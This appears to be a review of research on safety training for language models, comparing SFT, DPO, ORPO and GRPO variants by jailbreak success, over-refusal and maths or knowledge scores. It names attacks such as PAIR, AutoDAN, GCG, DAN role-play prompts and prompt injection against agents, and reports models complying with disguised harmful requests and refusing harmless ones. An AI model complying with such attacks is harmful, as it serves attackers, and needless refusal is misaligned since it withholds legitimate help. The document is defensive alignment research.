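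By a rough calculation, SFT could have moved the model's parameters hundreds of times as far as GRPO could. The team used the AdamW optimizer, which moves each parameter by roughly the learning rate or less at each update, however large the gradient is. SFT made three passes over 16,000 responses in batches of 16, or 3,000 updates, so at a learning rate of 0.0003 it could in principle move a parameter by about 0.9. GRPO made at most about 1,500 updates, even if its batches of 32 count single rollouts and not prompts, so at a learning rate of 0.000001 it could move a parameter by about 0.0015. Real movements are much smaller for both methods, since updates partly cancel and learning rates usually fall during training.

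A large difference in how far the models moved from their starting point could explain why TARS kept its mathematical ability and SFT didn't. Researchers usually attribute results like this to on-policy training, in which the model learns from responses it was already inclined to give and so has less need to change. *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization* (2025) describes earlier studies that give this explanation, in which RL left models closer to their starting point than SFT did and they forgot less as a result. TARS's results fit this account, but they would look much the same if the learning rate were the only cause.

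The effect of a lower learning rate on SFT's safety is less clear. If the model failed against PAIR because it had overfitted to its training prompts, a lower rate should improve both its safety and its mathematical performance. But a small model may need large updates to change how it responds to harmful requests, in which case a lower rate would preserve its mathematical performance but leave it just as easy to attack, or easier. Light SFT at 3 × 10⁻⁵ made the warm-started model slightly safer than the original, and it refused far fewer harmless requests. However, that model had seen only harmful prompts, and far fewer examples than the main SFT model, so it doesn't show how much a well-tuned SFT run could improve either measure.

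The comparison between TARS and the warm-started model it was trained from doesn't depend on the later SFT settings. GRPO made that model much safer, and the mix of prompts controlled how much helpfulness it lost. So RL added substantially to a light SFT stage, in five to ten hours on four workstation graphics processors. The study doesn't show whether more SFT, at a suitable learning rate, would have added as much. Finding out would require training the SFT and DPO models at several lower learning rates, choosing the best of each, and running the attacks again.

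Research outside safety gives some reason to expect the gap would shrink. *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization* reports that ordinary SFT can generalize as well as or better than RL with suitable training data. *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"* (2026) offers a theoretical reason: a larger SFT dataset covers more ways of solving a problem, including rare ones, whereas RL finds a range of solutions by exploring. In TARS, each prompt came with eight R1 traces, which give some variety but all come from one teacher. Kim and colleagues first tried to improve SFT by keeping the eight highest-scoring traces, which may have reduced the variety.

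*Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* (2026) argues that comparisons of SFT and RL often fail to separate the effects of optimization, data and the starting model's ability. It notes that many studies use small or early models, and that starting from an instruction-tuned model makes the effects of earlier alignment training hard to isolate. Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct is both small and instruction-tuned. Kim and colleagues suggest repeating the experiment on a model with no safety training, which might explore more during RL. Larger reasoning models could also respond differently, since they already write long traces and have much more mathematical ability to lose.

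## Adding a preference stage after supervised training

A preference stage adds examples of what not to write, which SFT data leave out. Three groups have trained models on safety reasoning with SFT, then applied DPO, and published scores from before and after DPO. In all three cases, the models resisted attacks better after DPO, and their scores in mathematics or general knowledge mostly changed little. But each group also introduced new prompts at the DPO stage, and only one checked whether more SFT would have worked as well. Results on models that don't reason at length are much less consistent.

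### What a rejected response adds

SFT lowers the probability of bad responses only indirectly. Probabilities sum to one, so making the example's next token more likely makes the alternatives less likely as a group, whether harmful or harmless. Suppose a fine-tuned model gets a harmful request framed as fiction, reasons that a story can't hurt anyone, and complies. The SFT data contain no such reasoning trace, so training does not target it specifically. With DPO, a developer can use that trace as the worse response in a preference pair and lower its probability directly.

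How hard DPO pushes on a pair depends on how far training has already separated the two responses. Let m be the expression inside σ in the DPO loss. For each pair, training moves the parameters in the direction

β × σ(−m) × [ ∇ log π(y⁺ | x) − ∇ log π(y⁻ | x) ]

where ∇ log π(y | x) is the direction that raises the log-probability of y fastest. At the start m is 0 and σ(−m) is 0.5. Once m reaches 3, σ(−m) is about 0.05 and the pair has little further influence.

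However, m measures how much the two probabilities have changed, not how high they are. Training can separate a pair completely and still leave the better response so unlikely that the model never writes it, especially when the pairs are off-policy.

### Building pairs from traces

*SaRO* (Mou, Luo and colleagues, 2025) built two kinds of pair from the same 580 harmful questions in BeaverTails, a public dataset in which humans have labelled responses as safe or unsafe. Those responses contain no reasoning, so GPT-4o wrote reasoning traces leading to the safe ones, and a version of Qwen2.5-72B without safety training wrote traces leading to the unsafe ones. This gave 2,188 answer pairs, each with a safe and an unsafe response.

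The other kind of preference pair compares better reasoning with worse. GPT-4o split each unsafe trace into steps and wrote a reflection for each step, pointing out the safety problem and redirecting the reasoning. Every trace with a reflection ends in the safe answer, and traces with earlier reflections rank higher. Mou and colleagues got 11,598 reasoning pairs this way, about 20 per question.

*STAIR* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) builds preference pairs from single reasoning steps. The model writes several continuations of the same partial trace and rates the final answers they lead to for safety and helpfulness. DPO then trains the model to prefer a good next step over a bad one. The two traces are identical before that step, so the loss applies only to the step where they differ.

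Hu, Datla and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment-Weighted DPO*, trained on pairs of whole responses but weighted the parts of each response. They had found that the trace and the answer disagreed in about 15% of their SFT model's failures, with sound reasoning before an unsafe answer or the reverse. The SFT model wrote five responses to each new prompt, and GPT-4o scored the trace, the answer and the whole response for harm from 0 to 1. They paired responses whose overall scores differed by more than 0.5.

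Hu and colleagues then calculated one DPO loss for the trace and another for the answer, and weighted each by its share of the difference in harm between the two responses. For example, if the worse response has harm scores of 0.4 for its trace and 0.9 for its answer, and the better one has scores of 0.2 and 0.1, the trace gets a weight of 0.2 and the answer 0.8. If the better response has the more harmful trace, the published formula gives the trace a negative weight, which reverses the preference for that part.

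Zhang and colleagues generate their preference pairs with the model they go on to train, as do Hu and colleagues. Mou and colleagues' pairs are off-policy on both sides, with GPT-4o writing the safe traces and Qwen the unsafe ones, so a model could in principle learn to prefer GPT-4o's style. This probably didn't happen, because models trained on the answer pairs separated safe from unsafe validation outputs poorly, and a difference in style should have made that easy.

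Hu and colleagues tested off-policy pairs by building them from the responses of a fine-tuned Llama-2-7B and using them to train three other models.

| Model | Attack success after SFT | After DPO on its own pairs | After DPO on Llama-2-7B's pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 7.60% | 0.58% | 1.85% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 5.42% | 0.81% | 1.69% |
| Mistral-7B | 6.57% | 0.91% | 3.05% |

Borrowed pairs gave most of the benefit, but attacks succeeded two to three times as often as with a model's own pairs. For Llama-3.2-3B, the learning rate may explain the whole gap. Hu and colleagues trained that model at 1 × 10⁻⁶ and the others at 5 × 10⁻⁷. When they trained it on its own pairs at the lower rate, attack success was 1.85%, the same as with borrowed pairs, and the general-knowledge scores were within 0.02 points of each other. The gaps for the other two models are harder to dismiss. All these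 models had learned to write traces from the same SFT data, so the borrowed responses probably resembled what each would have written itself.

### Scores before and after DPO

Mou and colleagues ran SFT on the base versions of Llama-3-8B and Qwen2-7B, using 10,505 examples with traces, about a quarter of them related to safety. They then ran one pass of DPO on the answer pairs and one on the reasoning pairs. Lower is better in every column except the last.

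| Model and stage | WildJailbreak attack success | AutoDAN attack success | PAIR attack success | XSTest over-refusal | MATH accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, SFT | 23.4% | 47.3% | 35.2% | 7.8% | 15.6% |
| + DPO, answer pairs | 17.4% | 33.1% | 33.4% | 6.7% | 15.0% |
| + DPO, reasoning pairs | 13.8% | 22.6% | 27.8% | 7.4% | 15.4% |
| Qwen2-7B, SFT | 27.2% | 33.7% | 43.9% | 3.7% | 48.6% |
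| + DPO, answer pairs | 20.8% | 23.8% | 33.8% | 4.4% | 49.4% |
| + DPO, reasoning pairs | 13.3% | 11.7% | 23.2% | 5.2% | 51.8% |

Both DPO steps reduced attack success on every test without clearly worsening mathematics performance or over-refusal. Coding scores on HumanEval changed by at most two points. Mou and colleagues mixed pairs about ordinary helpfulness into the DPO stage, which may be why the models didn't start refusing more. The AutoDAN and PAIR tests used fixed templates that other researchers had already generated, rather than searching for new attacks against each model.

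The answer pairs added both 580 new questions and a preference signal, so we can't tell which of the two helped. The reasoning pairs reused those questions, so new prompts can't explain the additional gain, but it could come from the extra pass of training on five times as many pairs. The traces also changed in the intended direction. Across 200 WildJailbreak prompts, GPT-4o found reflection and correction in 122 Llama traces after SFT, 175 after the answer pairs and 194 after the reasoning pairs.

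DPO improved safety much less in models trained to answer without a reasoning trace. Mou and colleagues fine-tuned both models on the same questions with the reasoning removed, then ran DPO on ordinary BeaverTails pairs. WildJailbreak attack success fell only from 39.8% to 36.2% for Llama and from 32.2% to 31.8% for Qwen. DPO may have more to correct when a model produces a trace, although the preference data differed too.

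Zhang and colleagues started from instruction-tuned models, which had already had some safety training. They ran SFT on nearly 20,000 examples with traces, half about safety and half about helpfulness, and then three rounds of DPO. The scores below are for StrongREJECT requests rewritten with PAIR and PAP. They range from 0 to 1, and higher is safer.

| Stage | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Qwen2-7B-Instruct |
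|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.41 | 0.38 |
| SFT | 0.65 | 0.74 |
| + DPO, round 1 | 0.70 | 0.76 |
| + DPO, round 2 | 0.80 | 0.81 |
| + DPO, round 3 | 0.88 | 0.85 |

SFT produced slightly more than half of Llama's improvement and about three-quarters of Qwen's. GSM8K scores rose by one to two points over the three DPO rounds. Zhang and colleagues used XSTest only to check that models refuse its harmful prompts, so their results don't rule out an increase in over-refusal.

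Each round used 10,000 safety and helpfulness prompts. The last two rounds also included 1,000 and 2,000 jailbreak prompts, respectively, which the SFT stage had not used. Llama's largest gains came in those two rounds.

Hu and colleagues report the lowest attack success rates of the three groups. They tested models on SorryBench, which restates harmful requests in 20 styles, including slang, persuasion, ciphers and other languages. They measured general knowledge with MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects. For Llama-3.1-8B, attack success fell from 5.42% after SFT to 0.81% after weighted DPO, while MMLU accuracy fell from 58.9% to 58.3%. Llama-3.2-3B had the largest drop in MMLU accuracy, about three points. Llama-2-7B improved least in safety, with attack success falling from 7.57% to 3.41%.

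The DPO stage added three training passes, using disguised harmful requests from WildJailbreak as prompts. The SFT data had included 4,000 safety prompts from BeaverTails but no disguised requests, so this was the models' first training on jailbreaks. The DPO data contained no harmless prompts, and Hu and colleagues report no over-refusal test. A model that had learned to refuse anything oddly phrased would do well on SorryBench, and MMLU wouldn't reveal the problem because its questions are plainly worded. GPT-4o scored the training pairs and appears to have graded the results as well.

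On Llama-3.1-8B, a baseline without traces reduced attack success from 9.22% to 1.00%, close to the full method's 0.81%. Hu and colleagues' description suggests that this baseline applied ordinary DPO after SFT on plain refusals. It did worse on Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B, mostly on prompts in other languages. Hu and colleagues also cite a seven-point drop in Mistral's MMLU score as a drawback of ordinary DPO, but the published figure and its standard deviation are identical to those for Llama-2-7B, so this is probably a copying error.

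### Separating the preference signal from extra training

Only Zhang and colleagues compared DPO with more SFT. After the SFT stage, they trained Llama in several ways on responses from its own search for good reasoning. The training runs in the first three rows of the table used the same number of samples.

| Training after SFT | StrongREJECT score |
|---|---|
| More SFT, on whole responses | 0.622 |
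| DPO, on pairs of whole responses | 0.666 |
| DPO, on pairs of steps (round 1) | 0.696 |
| The same step pairs, three times as many passes | 0.675 |
| Step pairs for all three rounds' prompts, built at once | 0.734 |
| Step pairs rebuilt after each round | 0.880 |

The model scored 0.654 before this further training, so more SFT made it slightly less safe and DPO made it slightly safer. This is the best evidence in the three studies that rejected responses themselves help. But the gap between SFT and DPO on whole responses is only 0.044, Zhang and colleagues give no error bars, and by default they trained for three passes with SFT and one with DPO.

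In the later rows, extra passes over the first round's pairs didn't help, and adding all the later prompts at once, jailbreaks included, raised the score to 0.734. Reaching the final 0.880 required rebuilding the pairs from the latest model after each round. Fresh pairs contain the mistakes the current model still makes. Each new round also resets the reference model, which lets training move further from the original model. The experiment doesn't separate these two causes, but together they added more than the switch from SFT to DPO.

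Hu and colleagues tested two versions of the STAIR model on SorryBench's 20 styles. Attack success was 3.09% for what is probably the SFT version and 1.33% after three DPO rounds. The benefit of Zhang and colleagues' DPO stage therefore also appears on another group's test, though there was little room for improvement.

DPO is also very sensitive to the learning rate. Hu and colleagues tried five rates on Llama-3.2-3B. At 5 × 10⁻⁸, attack success stayed at 7.57%, almost the same as after SFT. At 1 × 10⁻⁶, it fell to 0.58%. At 5 × 10⁻⁶, it rose to 6.93%, and MMLU accuracy fell to 26.1%, about what guessing would give. Kim and colleagues trained their smaller DPO model at sixty times that last rate, which is another reason not to treat its poor results as typical of DPO.

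### SFT, reasoning SFT and ORPO

Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026), in *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, compared plain SFT, SFT with reasoning traces, and ORPO (odds ratio preference optimization) on three base models. ORPO combines SFT on the better response with a penalty on the worse one, and it does this in a single stage without a reference model. The ORPO models wrote no reasoning traces.

| Model | WildJailbreak attack success: SFT / reasoning SFT / ORPO | XSTest over-refusal: SFT / reasoning SFT / ORPO |
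|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 47.8% / 45.3% / 21.8% | 59.6% / 42.8% / 34.4% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 44.2% / 38.6% / 3.4% | 36.0% / 0.8% / 31.6% |
| Qwen3-8B | 35.3% / 36.6% / 18.8% | 62.4% / 24.0% / 32.0% |

ORPO resisted disguised requests far better than either kind of SFT, but SFT on reasoning traces reduced over-refusal more on two of the three models. The training data differed between methods, although Nguyen and colleagues describe them as matched. Both SFT methods used 16,000 ordinary instructions and 4,000 BeaverTails prompts, whereas ORPO used 11,179 BeaverTails prompts. With nearly three times as many safety prompts, ORPO might have done better even if its penalty on worse responses had no effect. Nguyen and colleagues also didn't test a preference method on reasoning traces, the combination of most interest here.

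The experiment is more useful as a check on Hu and colleagues' scores, because it used their SFT data. After reasoning SFT on those data, Llama-3.1-8B had an attack success rate of 5.42% on SorryBench in Hu and colleagues' tests and 45.3% on WildJailbreak in Nguyen and colleagues' tests. The two groups used different graders as well as different prompts, but a gap this large suggests that SorryBench is a much easier test. An attack success rate below 1% on SorryBench may not carry over to harder attacks.

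### Mixed results without long reasoning

Two studies of models that don't reason at length show how unreliable DPO can be. In *Arabic Safety Alignment as Selective Refusal*, Zbib, Bazzi and Mohanna (2026) used SFT on mixtures of helpful answers and refusals, then added DPO. The DPO stage made one pass over 20,000 new preference pairs from existing datasets. Half the pairs taught the model to prefer refusals over harmful responses, and half taught it to prefer helpful answers over needless refusals.

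| Model | Harmless prompts refused, before → after DPO | Harmful prompts refused, before → after DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 18.6% → 13.7% | 92.4% → 89.5% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 22.6% → 17.9% | 92.8% → 86.1% |
| ALLaM-7B | 16.5% → 16.3% | 92.3% → 88.1% |
| Llama-3-8B | 22.0% → 31.3% | 92.8% → 96.2% |

After DPO, the Qwen models refused fewer harmful and harmless prompts, while Llama refused more of both. ALLaM, an Arabic-centred model, refused fewer harmful prompts and barely improved on harmless ones. No model improved more than negligibly on both measures, even though the preference pairs targeted both. The scores count refusals rather than harmful responses. An audit of 44 responses that did not effectively refuse harmful prompts found that only 25 were harmful.

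Some of the variation may be chance. Two Llama runs on another version of the pairs refused 29.5% and 74.8% of harmless prompts, although they nominally differed only in the order of the training file. Zbib and colleagues ran each ordering once, and the training software may have reshuffled the files anyway.

In *Manacá-1B-Instruct-2* (2026), Menezes, Cardoso and Porto report that DPO failed to make a Portuguese model with 1.7 billion parameters refuse harmful prompts. It failed with all three sets of preference pairs they tried. One set came from an existing dataset, one was built from the model's own harmful responses, and one consisted of about 28,000 pairs from other groups. In the longer of two runs on the model's own responses, training accuracy reached nearly 100%, yet the model refused none of 16 held-out harmful prompts.

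The published training figures help explain how this can happen. Accuracy is the share of pairs in which the better response gained more probability, relative to the reference model, than the worse one. By the end of the run, the average reward for the better response, which is β times its log ratio, was 0.85. With β at 0.1, a typical refusal had become e^8.5, or about 5,000, times more likely. If its original probability was one in a billion, it would still be very unlikely. The harmful responses in the pairs had become about one-sixth as likely, but the model could still comply using many other wordings.

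Menezes and colleagues first tried DPO before any safety SFT, when the model almost never refused, and it failed. They then switched to SFT on written refusals, mixed with helpful answers and general data, and the final model refused 97.2% of 218 held-out harmful prompts. If a model almost never refuses, DPO can make a refusal thousands of times more likely and still leave it unlikely, so the SFT stage has to come first. The failure is therefore not evidence against DPO after SFT.

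## Adding a GRPO stage, and why it can fail to learn

GRPO depends even more than DPO on what a model already does. A developer can put a refusal into a DPO pair even if the model would never write one. GRPO learns only from the model's own rollouts, so it can't reinforce safe responses if none of those rollouts is safe.

Studies that scored models before and after a GRPO stage differ on how much it adds to SFT. In two, GRPO made the models safer, but SFT had already produced about 80% to 90% of the improvement. In a third, with 12 teacher-student model pairings, GRPO brought no clear gain on average. A hybrid that runs SFT and GRPO at the same time scored best, though its ablation leaves some doubt about which part was responsible.

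### When a group of rollouts teaches nothing

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking GRPO for Large Reasoning Model Safety Alignment*, worked out how often GRPO gets a useful comparison. Suppose a model responds safely to a certain harmful prompt with probability p, and GRPO samples G independent rollouts. All of them are safe with probability pᴳ, and all of them are unsafe with probability (1 − p)ᴳ. In every other case the group contains both kinds, so

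P(mixed group) = 1 − pᴳ − (1 − p)ᴳ

| Chance that one rollout is safe | 4 rollouts | 8 rollouts | 16 rollouts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 88% | 99% | over 99% |
| 20% | 59% | 83% | 97% |
| 5% | 19% | 34% | 56% |
| 1% | 4% | 8% | 15% |

When a model responds safely half the time, nearly every group of eight rollouts contains both safe and unsafe responses. At a 5% safe rate, only about a third of groups do, and at 1%, only about one in twelve. Sampling more rollouts helps slowly. At 1%, a developer would need 69 to have an even chance of getting at least one safe response.

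When every response that GRPO samples for a prompt is unsafe, the rewards are equal, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that group. The same happens when every response is safe, but then the model has little left to learn. The model therefore learns least from the prompts on which it is most consistently unsafe.

Chen and colleagues ran plain GRPO on Qwen3 and R1-Distill models, using harmful prompts and a reward of 0 or 1. In about half of the groups of eight, every response was unsafe and so received the same reward. If every prompt had the same chance p of a safe response, p would be about 8%. More likely, the prompts varied, and the model nearly always failed on some and usually succeeded on others.

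A graded reward avoids exact ties, but GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, which cancels out the size of the differences. If seven unsafe rollouts score 0.12 and an eighth, also unsafe, scores 0.13, the eighth gets an advantage of +2.65, the same as if it were the group's only safe rollout. Training then makes responses like the eighth more likely, even though it is barely less harmful than the others and the gap may only be grader noise.

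The formula also gives a reason to run SFT first. If SFT raises the chance of a safe response from 1% to 20%, the share of groups of eight that contain both safe and unsafe responses rises from 8% to 83%. Pathmanathan and Huang's resampling experiment fits this, since after SFT their models often produced a safe response on a retry.

### How an entropy bonus can spread unsafe responses

To keep the model exploring, some versions of GRPO add an entropy bonus, which rewards the model for spreading its probability over many responses. In a group where every advantage is zero, only this bonus and the Kullback–Leibler (KL) penalty still affect training.

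Chen and colleagues derived what these two terms favour when every response within the model's reach is unsafe. Let a be the weight of the KL penalty and b the weight of the entropy bonus. Over the unsafe responses y, the remaining objective is

a × Σ π(y) log π₀(y) − (a + b) × Σ π(y) log π(y)

Setting its derivative to zero, with the probabilities constrained to sum to one, gives

π(y) ∝ π₀(y)^α , where α = a / (a + b)

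Any b above zero makes α less than 1, which makes the new distribution flatter than the reference. The experiments set both weights to 1.0, so α is 0.5. Suppose the reference model gives 90% of its probability to one unsafe response and 10% to another. Taking square roots changes the ratio from 9:1 to 3:1. The probabilities become 75% and 25%, so the model's unsafe responses are more varied, but the model is no safer.

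On difficult prompts in the training runs, the share of unsafe responses stayed high while their semantic entropy (a measure of how many different meanings they cover) rose throughout.

However, this conclusion depends on the assumption that no safe response is within reach. Suppose the model gives 99% of its probability to one unsafe response and 1% to a safe one. The same formula raises the safe response to about 9%, and the chance of a mixed group of eight rises from 8% to 53%. This example favors the entropy bonus, because a real model spreads its probability over a vast number of wordings, most of them unsafe. Still, an entropy bonus can help a model find a rare refusal as well as new ways to comply. The standard GRPO objective has no entropy bonus, so this problem affects only recipes that add one.

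### Plain GRPO on four base models

Chen and colleagues then compared GRPO with several SFT recipes on two Qwen3 models and two R1-Distill models, all of which write long reasoning traces. Their main measure, the average safety error (lower is better), is the mean of four percentages: the harmful-response rates on HarmBench, StrongREJECT and WildJailbreak, and the over-refusal rate on XSTest.

| Model | Error, untrained | Error, SFT on STAR-1 | Error, GRPO | Over-refusal, STAR-1 / GRPO |
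|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 22.58 | 20.36 | 24.94 | 6.8% / 0.8% |
| Qwen3-8B | 19.57 | 15.44 | 15.52 | 6.8% / 2.0% |
| R1-Distill-7B | 43.73 | 38.02 | 24.69 | 2.4% / 6.4% |
| R1-Distill-8B | 39.10 | 13.59 | 16.12 | 12.0% / 25.6% |

The winner changes with the base model, often because of one benchmark. On Qwen3-4B, GRPO scored worse on average than no training, entirely because the harmful-response rate on StrongREJECT rose from 8.31% to 31.95%. The rate fell by six to nine points on HarmBench and WildJailbreak. If the StrongREJECT rate had not changed, GRPO's average would have been 19.03, slightly better than STAR-1's. StrongREJECT consists of plain requests, and GRPO lowered the rate on the same test for Qwen3-8B, so a single bad run is a plausible explanation for the increase.

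On Qwen3-8B, STAR-1 and GRPO roughly tied. STAR-1 led by 0.08 points when Llama-Guard-3 graded the harmful responses and by 0.24 when humans graded them, while GRPO led by 0.86 when GPT-6 graded them.

GRPO did clearly better on R1-Distill-7B, but part of its lead may be due to a weak result for STAR-1. After STAR-1 training, the model still responded harmfully to about half of the harmful prompts. Wang and colleagues had reported that the same model responded safely 93.3% of the time after STAR-1 training, though on a partly different set of tests.

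For R1-Distill-8B, the ranking of GRPO and STAR-1 depends on the measure. On the three harmful tests alone, GRPO did slightly better, averaging 13.0% against STAR-1's 14.1% (lower is better). GRPO fell behind overall only because its model refused a quarter of XSTest's harmless prompts, up from 0.4% before training.

GRPO improved the R1-Distill models far more than the Qwen3 models. The R1-Distill models had more room to improve, since they began with harmful-response rates of 52% to 58%, compared with 26% to 30% for Qwen3. Based on the mixed-group formula, they may also have produced more mixed groups. A model that responds safely about half the time could produce mixed groups on most prompts, whereas one that consistently refuses most requests and complies with the rest would produce few. Average rates can't confirm this because they don't show whether a model's responses vary on the same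 prompt or only between prompts.

None of these comparisons isolates the training signal. GRPO used 324,000 responses (4,500 updates of 72 rollouts each), while STAR-1 has 1,000 examples. The settings may also have limited GRPO's performance. A KL weight of 1.0 keeps the model close to its starting point, and an entropy bonus of 1.0 encourages varied responses whether or not they are safe. Lowering both might improve plain GRPO's results. In the same comparison, ThinkSafe, which fine-tunes a model on its own safe responses, beat GRPO by a wide margin on both Qwen3 models but lost to it on both R1-Distill models.

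Chen and colleagues also tested other ways of training Qwen3-8B. The average error was 17.92 with DPO, 15.52 with GRPO, and 12.49 with SFT followed by GRPO. This order fits the idea that starting from an SFT model helps GRPO learn, but they report no score for the SFT model before GRPO, so how much GRPO itself contributed is unknown. The row for SFT followed by GRPO also lists 23.24% for both HarmBench and WildJailbreak, which may be a copying error.

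They also tried three existing remedies for vanishing advantages, GDPO, NGRPO and MDP-GRPO, which other researchers had developed outside safety training. All three scored between 16.09 and 16.54, slightly worse than plain GRPO. Repairing the advantages may not be enough if training still includes no safe responses to the prompts that are difficult for the model.

### Beacon, a hybrid of SFT and GRPO

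Chen and colleagues' method, Beacon, in effect continues SFT during the GRPO stage. For every harmful prompt, it adds an ordinary SFT loss on a safe reference response, including the reasoning trace, to the GRPO objective. This loss doesn't depend on the rollouts, so it moves the model towards safety even when every rollout in a group is unsafe.

Beacon makes three other changes:

- It filters the rollouts. It pairs the rollout that has the highest advantage with the one that has the lowest, the second highest with the second lowest, and so on. It then trains on the 75% of pairs with the widest gaps, which means six rollouts out of eight.
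- It scores harmful and harmless prompts differently. A response to a harmful prompt gets its safety score. A response to a harmless prompt gets either its safety score or the mean of its scores for safety, usefulness and honesty, whichever is lower. A needless refusal with scores of 0.9, 0.1 and 0.5 would therefore get 0.5, not 0.9.
- It adds a further KL penalty on harmless prompts only, which keeps the model close to its original behaviour when there is nothing to refuse.

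Beacon had the lowest average error on all four models: 1.69 on Qwen3-4B, 1.88 on Qwen3-8B, 16.26 on R1-Distill-7B and 6.27 on R1-Distill-8B. It also had the lowest error at all five Qwen3 sizes from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. But its gains over GRPO were uneven. On HarmBench, R1-Distill-7B responded harmfully to 30.90% of prompts with Beacon and 31.89% with GRPO, while R1-Distill-8B did slightly worse with Beacon (20.93%) than with GRPO (18.77%).

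Much of the improvement on the Qwen3 models could come from the reference responses alone. They are ThinkSafe's training data, and SFT on them had already brought Qwen3-8B down to 4.50.

The ablation, also on Qwen3-8B, removed one component at a time.

| Version | Average safety error | XSTest over-refusal |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO with filtering only | 5.16 | 10.2% |
| GRPO with filtering and the SFT loss | 2.36 | 14.4% |
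| Beacon without filtering | 5.42 | 1.4% |
| Beacon without the SFT loss | 4.68 | 1.6% |
| Beacon without the separate rewards | 2.04 | 7.8% |
| Beacon without the extra KL penalty | 2.25 | 6.6% |
| Full Beacon | 1.88 | 1.2% |

Over-refusal increases severalfold without either the separate rewards or the extra KL penalty. The SFT loss also helps, but less than the theory suggests. Without it, the error is 4.68, compared with 15.52 for plain GRPO.

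The effect of filtering is harder to explain. Adding it to GRPO apparently cut the error from 15.52 to 5.16, and removing it from Beacon hurt results more than removing the SFT loss. But filtering only discards rollouts and can't create a safe response in a group that has none, so the theory doesn't predict such a large effect. The GRPO baseline may have differed from the ablation runs in some other setting, such as the reward.

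The error of 2.36 can't be the average of the same four tests, because an over-refusal rate of 14.4% alone would contribute 3.6 points to that average. Chen and colleagues credit the SFT loss with raising the share of safe rollouts on harmful prompts from 24.34% to 49.74%. But the version with every component except the SFT loss reached 50.38%, so the loss isn't necessary for that increase.

A separate test ran four attacks (GCG, PAIR, AutoDAN and TAP) on 300 HarmBench behaviours. On average, 1.33% of attacks succeeded against Beacon and about 11.8% against plain GRPO. Beacon had the lowest rate under three of the attacks and tied with SafeChain under AutoDAN. These rates are surprisingly low, because even without an attack, GRPO's four models responded harmfully to between 19% and 33% of HarmBench prompts, and Beacon's to between 3% and 31%. An effective attack should raise those figures,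 so the test probably used weaker attack prompts or a stricter definition of success. The test is therefore better evidence of how the methods rank than of how well Beacon would withstand a determined attacker.

### What GRPO added after SFT

Measuring GRPO's contribution requires a score for the same model just before the GRPO stage. *InvThink* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2025), from a different group than TARS, reports this score for three models. Before answering, a model trained with its method lists the ways its answer could cause harm, analyses the consequences and writes constraints to prevent them.

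They ran SFT on about 30,000 examples with traces from Gemini 2.5 Pro, then ran GRPO on a fifth of the data with four rollouts per prompt. The reward came from OpenAI's moderation service, which scored only the final answer. The table shows results on TRIDENT, a set of 2,652 harmful requests that breach professional ethics in finance, law and medicine. Three judge models rated each response from 1 (harmless) to 5.

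| Model | Untrained | SFT | SFT, then GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-7B | 3.15 | 2.22 | 1.97 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 3.38 | 1.71 | 1.53 |
| Qwen3-8B | 3.12 | 1.58 | 1.22 |

GRPO helped every model, and SFT accounted for 79% to 90% of the total improvement. GRPO added about as much to models trained with SFT on the original responses, without the new traces, so its benefit doesn't seem to depend on this style of reasoning.

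Kim and colleagues also ran GRPO without SFT on Qwen3-8B. It scored 1.43, better than SFT alone. In *Think-Reflect-Revise*, by contrast, RL alone did worse than SFT alone. The results may differ because Qwen3-8B already wrote enough safe responses to give GRPO mixed groups. But the GRPO stage took 45 GPU-hours on top of 27 for SFT, and no run used the extra time for more SFT.

In *On-Policy Self-Evolution via Failure Trajectories for Agentic Safety Alignment*, Yin, Li and Wang (2026) kept the training budget the same across their ablation. They studied agents, which are models that carry out tasks by calling software tools, and their data are sequences of actions instead of safety reasoning. Their method, FATE, collects the agent's failures and has the same model propose eight repairs for each. Automatic checks score the repairs for security, task completion, needless refusal and valid tool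 use. FATE then runs SFT on the best repairs, followed by a version of GRPO that uses all four scores as its reward.

| Training of Qwen3-8B | Injection attacks that succeeded | Tasks completed under attack | Harmful requests carried out | Harmful requests properly refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81.2% | 13.2% | 71.9% | 15.6% |
| SFT only | 57.2% | 36.1% | 17.2% | 75.0% |
| SFT, then GRPO on safety alone | 55.2% | 28.6% | 14.1% | 70.3% |
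| SFT, then GRPO on all four scores | 54.0% | 39.2% | 12.5% | 81.2% |

SFT again produced about 90% of the improvement on each measure. GRPO then added three to six points, which extra training can't explain because the SFT-only agent had the same training budget. But the test of harmful requests seems small. Every figure in its two columns is a multiple of 1/64, and if it used 64 requests, GRPO's improvement from 17.2% to 12.5% is a difference of only three requests.

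FATE's version of GRPO also avoids some of the problems that Chen and colleagues describe. It subtracts the group's mean reward but doesn't divide by the standard deviation, so trivial differences between rollouts have little effect. The prompt for each group of rollouts includes the model's failed attempt and the feedback from the checks, which should make a good rollout more likely. The objective has no entropy bonus, and its KL weight is 0.01, a hundredth of the weight in the Beacon experiments.

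Pathmanathan and Huang's results are much less favourable to GRPO. They published scores after SFT and after GRPO for the same 12 pairings of three R1-Distill teachers with four small students. The figures below average each student's attack success rates over the three teachers. DAN is a set of 1,405 jailbreak prompts, many of which tell the model to play a character without rules.

| Student | DAN, SFT → GRPO | WildJailbreak, SFT → GRPO | StrongREJECT, SFT → GRPO |
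|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 15.8% → 19.5% | 13.8% → 19.5% | 13.0% → 12.6% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 27.5% → 17.3% | 25.6% → 18.2% | 13.6% → 11.4% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 23.0% → 28.2% | 18.9% → 27.1% | 16.6% → 18.0% |
| Gemma-3-1B | 30.4% → 30.4% | 28.8% → 27.8% | 20.9% → 18.5% |
| All 12 pairings | 24.2% → 23.9% | 21.8% → 23.2% | 16.0% → 15.1% |

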